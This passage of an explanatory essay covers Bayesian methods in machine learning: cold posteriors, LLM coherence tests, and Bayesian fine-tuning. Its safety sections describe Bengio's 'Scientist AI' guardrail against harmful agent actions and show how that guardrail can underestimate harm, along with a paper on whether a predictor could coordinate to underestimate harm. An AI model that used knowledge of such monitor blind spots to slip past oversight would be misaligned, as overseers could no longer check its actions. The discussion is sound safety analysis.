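In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to approximate the posterior as closely as possible, however much computation it took. They used 512 specialized processors to run a Monte Carlo method that uses the whole dataset at every step. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They found little evidence of a cold posterior effect. At a temperature of 1, averaging the predictions of their sampled networks gave better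 results than ordinary networks or deep ensembles did. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images.

That can't be the whole explanation, since Seth Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist even when a network handles the altered copies in a properly Bayesian way. Laurence Aitchison had suggested another cause in 2021. People who build image datasets often keep a picture only if several labellers agree on it. If each of three labellers would independently answer "cat" with probability *p*, all three do so with probability *p*³, but the standard likelihood uses *p*. A cold posterior would partly correct this mistake in the likelihood.

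How much cooling helps also depends on the approximation. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven methods on three collections of images, without adding altered copies. They tried four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The shape of the prior hardly mattered. Cooling helped a great deal with the variational methods that treat weights as independent, possibly because those methods can make forecasts too uncertain and cooling offsets this. It helped much less with methods that keep several whole networks and push them apart.

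The cold posterior effect doesn't refute conditionalization, because it seems to have several causes, each of which is a way the calculation differs from what an ideal Bayesian with the right model would do. But Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to choose the approximation first, and then choose the temperature by testing predictions on data left out of training. Anyone who follows this advice is judging networks by their accuracy, and will accept a temperature other than 1 if it predicts better.

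### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Bayesian inference to make AI safer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators worry that people could lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only explains and predicts. One part of it would generate theories that explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The Scientist AI could help human scientists and serve as a guardrail for agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

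An average may not be cautious enough for this purpose. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper limit on the true probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The products add up to an average of 10.2%. The cautious method instead picks the theory with the largest product, which is B, and uses its figure of 20%.

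This method works whenever the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the chosen theory's posterior is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as large. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior if its prior isn't zero and the observations are independent draws from it.

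The argument depends on having enough evidence and on a prior that includes the true theory. If theory C is true but there isn't yet enough evidence for it, the guardrail will report a 20% chance of harm for an action whose true chance is 90%. If the prior leaves out the true theory, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as in Berk's theorem. Those theories may still be badly wrong about disasters, as the homeowner's closest hypothesis was about severe floods. The argument also assumes the exact posterior, but a real guardrail would have only an approximation, which might rank the theories in the wrong order.

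The 2025 proposal claims that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that extra computation can bring it closer to. That solution is the posterior for a given prior and set of data. If the posterior is wrong, getting closer to it may not help.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a safety argument relative to the Bayesian posterior, which it acknowledges can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. The argument does not cover harm from these honest mistakes. The paper proves, under assumptions about the training process, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions,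 and nothing in the training rewards that.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to improve the evidence the system learns from. If many websites claim that a herb cures cancer, the system should learn that people made this claim, not that the herb works. It can then consider why people might have made the claim if it were false. This is good Bayesian practice because it describes more accurately what the system has observed. But Bengio and colleagues specify only what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve, and don't supply a finished algorithm.

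### A robot that can ask

Keeping track of uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to consult people. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 to its owner if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and its posterior gives a 60% probability that she will like it. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot asks first and acts only if she approves, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, so the robot should ask. But a robot that replaced its posterior with a single estimate, that the action is worth exactly 2, would act without asking, because it would calculate a value of only 1.8 for asking, given that the owner might wrongly refuse.

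Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, they represented a person's values as a randomly drawn smooth function and generated 30 noisy choices from it. A robot had to learn the values from these choices, then act, do nothing or defer to the person. One version of the robot used only the most probable set of values. Three others approximated the posterior distribution, with methods that ranged from a bell-curve approximation, which takes little compute, to sampling, which takes much more.

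The version with a single estimate never deferred, as a theorem in the same paper implies. The other three deferred when that was best and made similar decisions, though sampling came closest to the optimal ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

This is good evidence that a rough posterior can be enough, at least when the model is right. But the simulated people's values came from the same kind of distribution that the robots used as their prior, so the experiment tests approximation, not what happens when the model is wrong. It also doesn't show that only a Bayesian robot would ask, since an engineer could program a robot to check with its owner before any expensive action. Benavoli and colleagues also reject an assumption behind Savage's theorem, that people can rank every pair of options. They argue that a robot should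 allow for people who can't, like Lena with her two careers, because someone forced to choose between such options may choose differently each time and look irrational.

### Why a good predictor may resemble a Bayesian

A language model learns by predicting text one piece, or token, at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average log loss of its predictions.

To see why this favours Bayesian forecasts, suppose the training data consist of many sequences from different tasks. For each sequence, somebody picks a task θ with probability P(θ) and then draws the items x₁, x₂ and so on independently from that task. The log loss is strictly proper, so the best forecast after *n* items is the actual frequency with which each possible next item follows those *n* items in the training distribution. That frequency is

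sum over all θ of P(next item | θ) × P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ).

This is called the posterior predictive, the average of the tasks' own forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Suppose half the sequences come from coins that land heads 80% of the time, and half from coins that land heads 20% of the time. Of 10,000 sequences, about 5,000 start with a head. Of these, 4,000 come from the first kind of coin, and 3,200 of them continue with another head. The other 1,000 come from the second kind, and 200 of them continue with another head. So a second head follows the first in 3,400 of 5,000 sequences, or 68% of the time. A predictor that learns this frequency gives the same forecast as a Bayesian who, after seeing one head, becomes 80% confident that the coin is the first kind, although nobody has told the predictor that there are two kinds.

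The prior here is how common each task was in training. It needn't match anyone's opinion or suit the situations in which people later use the model. If this predictor were given flips of a fair coin, it would swing between two wrong hypotheses, as Clara did, even after perfect training. The argument also depends on training finding the lowest possible loss. It doesn't cover the further training that developers use to turn a language model into a chatbot, which often rewards answers that people like.

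*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian inference to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The researchers suggested that documents tend to stay on one subject, so a model has to infer the subject to predict the text well. Given a prompt, the model can infer what the examples have in common in the same way. They trained small networks on artificial text with this structure, and in-context learning appeared. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account from toy settings to large language models.

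### Forecasts that drift

An argument about ideal predictors doesn't establish how real models behave. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested several real models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* For example, a drug company might have results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and ask a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the model should give patients 51 and 100 the same chance of recovery. The results the model makes up for patients 51 to 99 contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its forecast for patient 100.

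If a Bayesian treats the order of observations as irrelevant, their current forecast always equals the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they might make after the next observation. This is called the martingale property. Suppose someone thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely and then sees one head. Their probability of heads on the second toss is 2/3, and so is their probability of heads on the third. If the second toss lands heads, which has probability 2/3, their forecast for the third rises to 3/4. If it lands tails, which has probability 1/3, their forecast falls to 1/2. The weighted average of these two forecasts is still 2/3.

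Falck and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, 50 results from a biased coin and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 results, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, violations were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they ran except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about symptoms and diseases.

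In a further test, Falck and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin shrank as the models saw more tosses. It shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They suggest that the extra training behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may explain why those models did worse on the coin tests than the largest GPT-3.

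In one sense, however, a language model can't fail to be Bayesian. The probabilities it gives to successive tokens multiply to a probability for every possible text, and each forecast is a conditional probability from that distribution. If we treat these probabilities as credences about text, they are coherent, and the model conditionalizes on every token it reads. The tests show that order affects the model's distribution when it shouldn't. Sam's prior about ravens had the same fault without violating either core Bayesian norm. The drug company still has good reason not to let such a model fill in its missing patients.

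### Probabilities that chatbots state

The probability a chatbot states when asked how likely something is need not match the probabilities it uses to choose its words, and its stated probabilities need not be consistent with each other. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested this in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results may not hold for newer models.

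In their first study, Vitali and Banaji gave each model a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji ran this 420 times with each model and compared its second estimates of the probability with those that Bayes' theorem gives from its other estimates.

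Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both moved in the right direction and came close to the Bayesian answer. But in at least 99% of the runs, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever performed it must be the doctor, so the only coherent answer is 100%. Claude gave that answer in all 210 runs in which the question about percentages came first, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last. Question order also had a large effect on GPT-4o. In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, question order affected people less, and they allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery.

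The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a second study, which ran each model 840 times. The models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated a stranger who hears that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o gave median ratings of 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 1. People had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models, like people, condemn others for reasoning as they do themselves.

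This conclusion seems too strong. In the first study, the models nearly always estimated that no nurse performs surgery. If that is true, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, the stranger is wrong, and consistency requires low ratings for accuracy. Consistency doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible rating for fairness in every run, but fairness is a moral judgement that Bayes' theorem doesn't settle. The effect of question order is better evidence against the models' reasoning, because it shows that a model's answers can conflict with its own stated figures.

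One remedy is to leave the arithmetic to another program. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a language model suggests factors that might affect the answer, and a Bayesian network calculates the probability from them. The network calculates consistently, but it can't account for factors the language model failed to suggest.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another remedy is to teach the model itself to reason better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights for a user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to work out how much the user cares about each. The researchers trained one version of a language model to copy the recommendations of a Bayesian program,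 and another on the flights that users preferred.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues tested these models again. The Gemma 2 9B version trained on the Bayesian program agreed with that program 84% of the time. The version trained on users' true preferences agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

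A model can learn more from the Bayesian program's guesses, some of them wrong, than from correct answers, because early in a conversation the right answer depends on preferences that the user hasn't yet revealed. The program's guess reflects what the evidence supports so far, which is what the model has to learn. However, the comparison favours the version trained on the guesses, since it measures agreement with the program that this version learned to copy.

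Tsvilodub and colleagues also searched the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B for estimates of the user's preferences, and found them in both trained versions. Replacing an estimate often changed the Bayesian-trained version's recommendation in the right way, but hardly affected the other version's. When they used each version's estimates to calculate expected value explicitly, agreement with the Bayesian program rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version and from 69% to 78% for the other. The Bayesian-trained version was therefore already making nearly full use of the estimates they could find, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from inaccurate estimates.

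The training therefore taught the model something like Bayesian inference for this task. But the researchers had listed every preference a user in the task could have, so the hypothesis space always included the user's true preferences. A traveller who hates one particular airline would fall outside that list, and the model could learn nothing useful about her from the Bayesian program.

### What more computation can fix

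Suppose a guardrail estimates the average probability of harm under theories A, B and C by simulation. With 100 simulated outcomes, its estimate will typically differ from the exact figure of 10.2% by about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 by only about 0.3. More computation can also bring a neural network's forecasts closer to the true posterior average, or bring a language model closer to the lowest possible loss on its training data. Some problems will remain infeasible because approximate inference is intractable in the worst case, but designers can often improve the approximation by using more computation.

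Now suppose the true theory is a fourth one, D, under which the action has a 90% chance of causing harm. As the guardrail simulates more outcomes from A, B and C, its estimate will still approach 10.2%. Collecting more data won't reliably correct the estimate, and more computation can't fix a poor prior or a wrong likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues found that even their very accurate posteriors gave surprisingly poor predictions when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

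Computation can help indirectly by searching for theories that nobody has listed, as one part of the Scientist AI would do. The search might find D, but it can only find theories that the system can express. The weight the system gives a new theory also depends on its prior.

Designers can test the approximation and the model separately. To test the approximation, they can generate artificial data from the model's own prior, which guarantees that the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues did this with small networks, and the cold posterior effect disappeared, with predictions best at a temperature of 1. To test the model, designers have to compare its forecasts with real data from the conditions in which people will use it. If a system passes the first test and fails the second, more computation on the same model is unlikely to fix the problem. The second test is hardest to carry out for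 a guardrail against catastrophes, because the events it should prevent are rare or have never happened, so there may be no real cases to reveal that the model is missing a theory.
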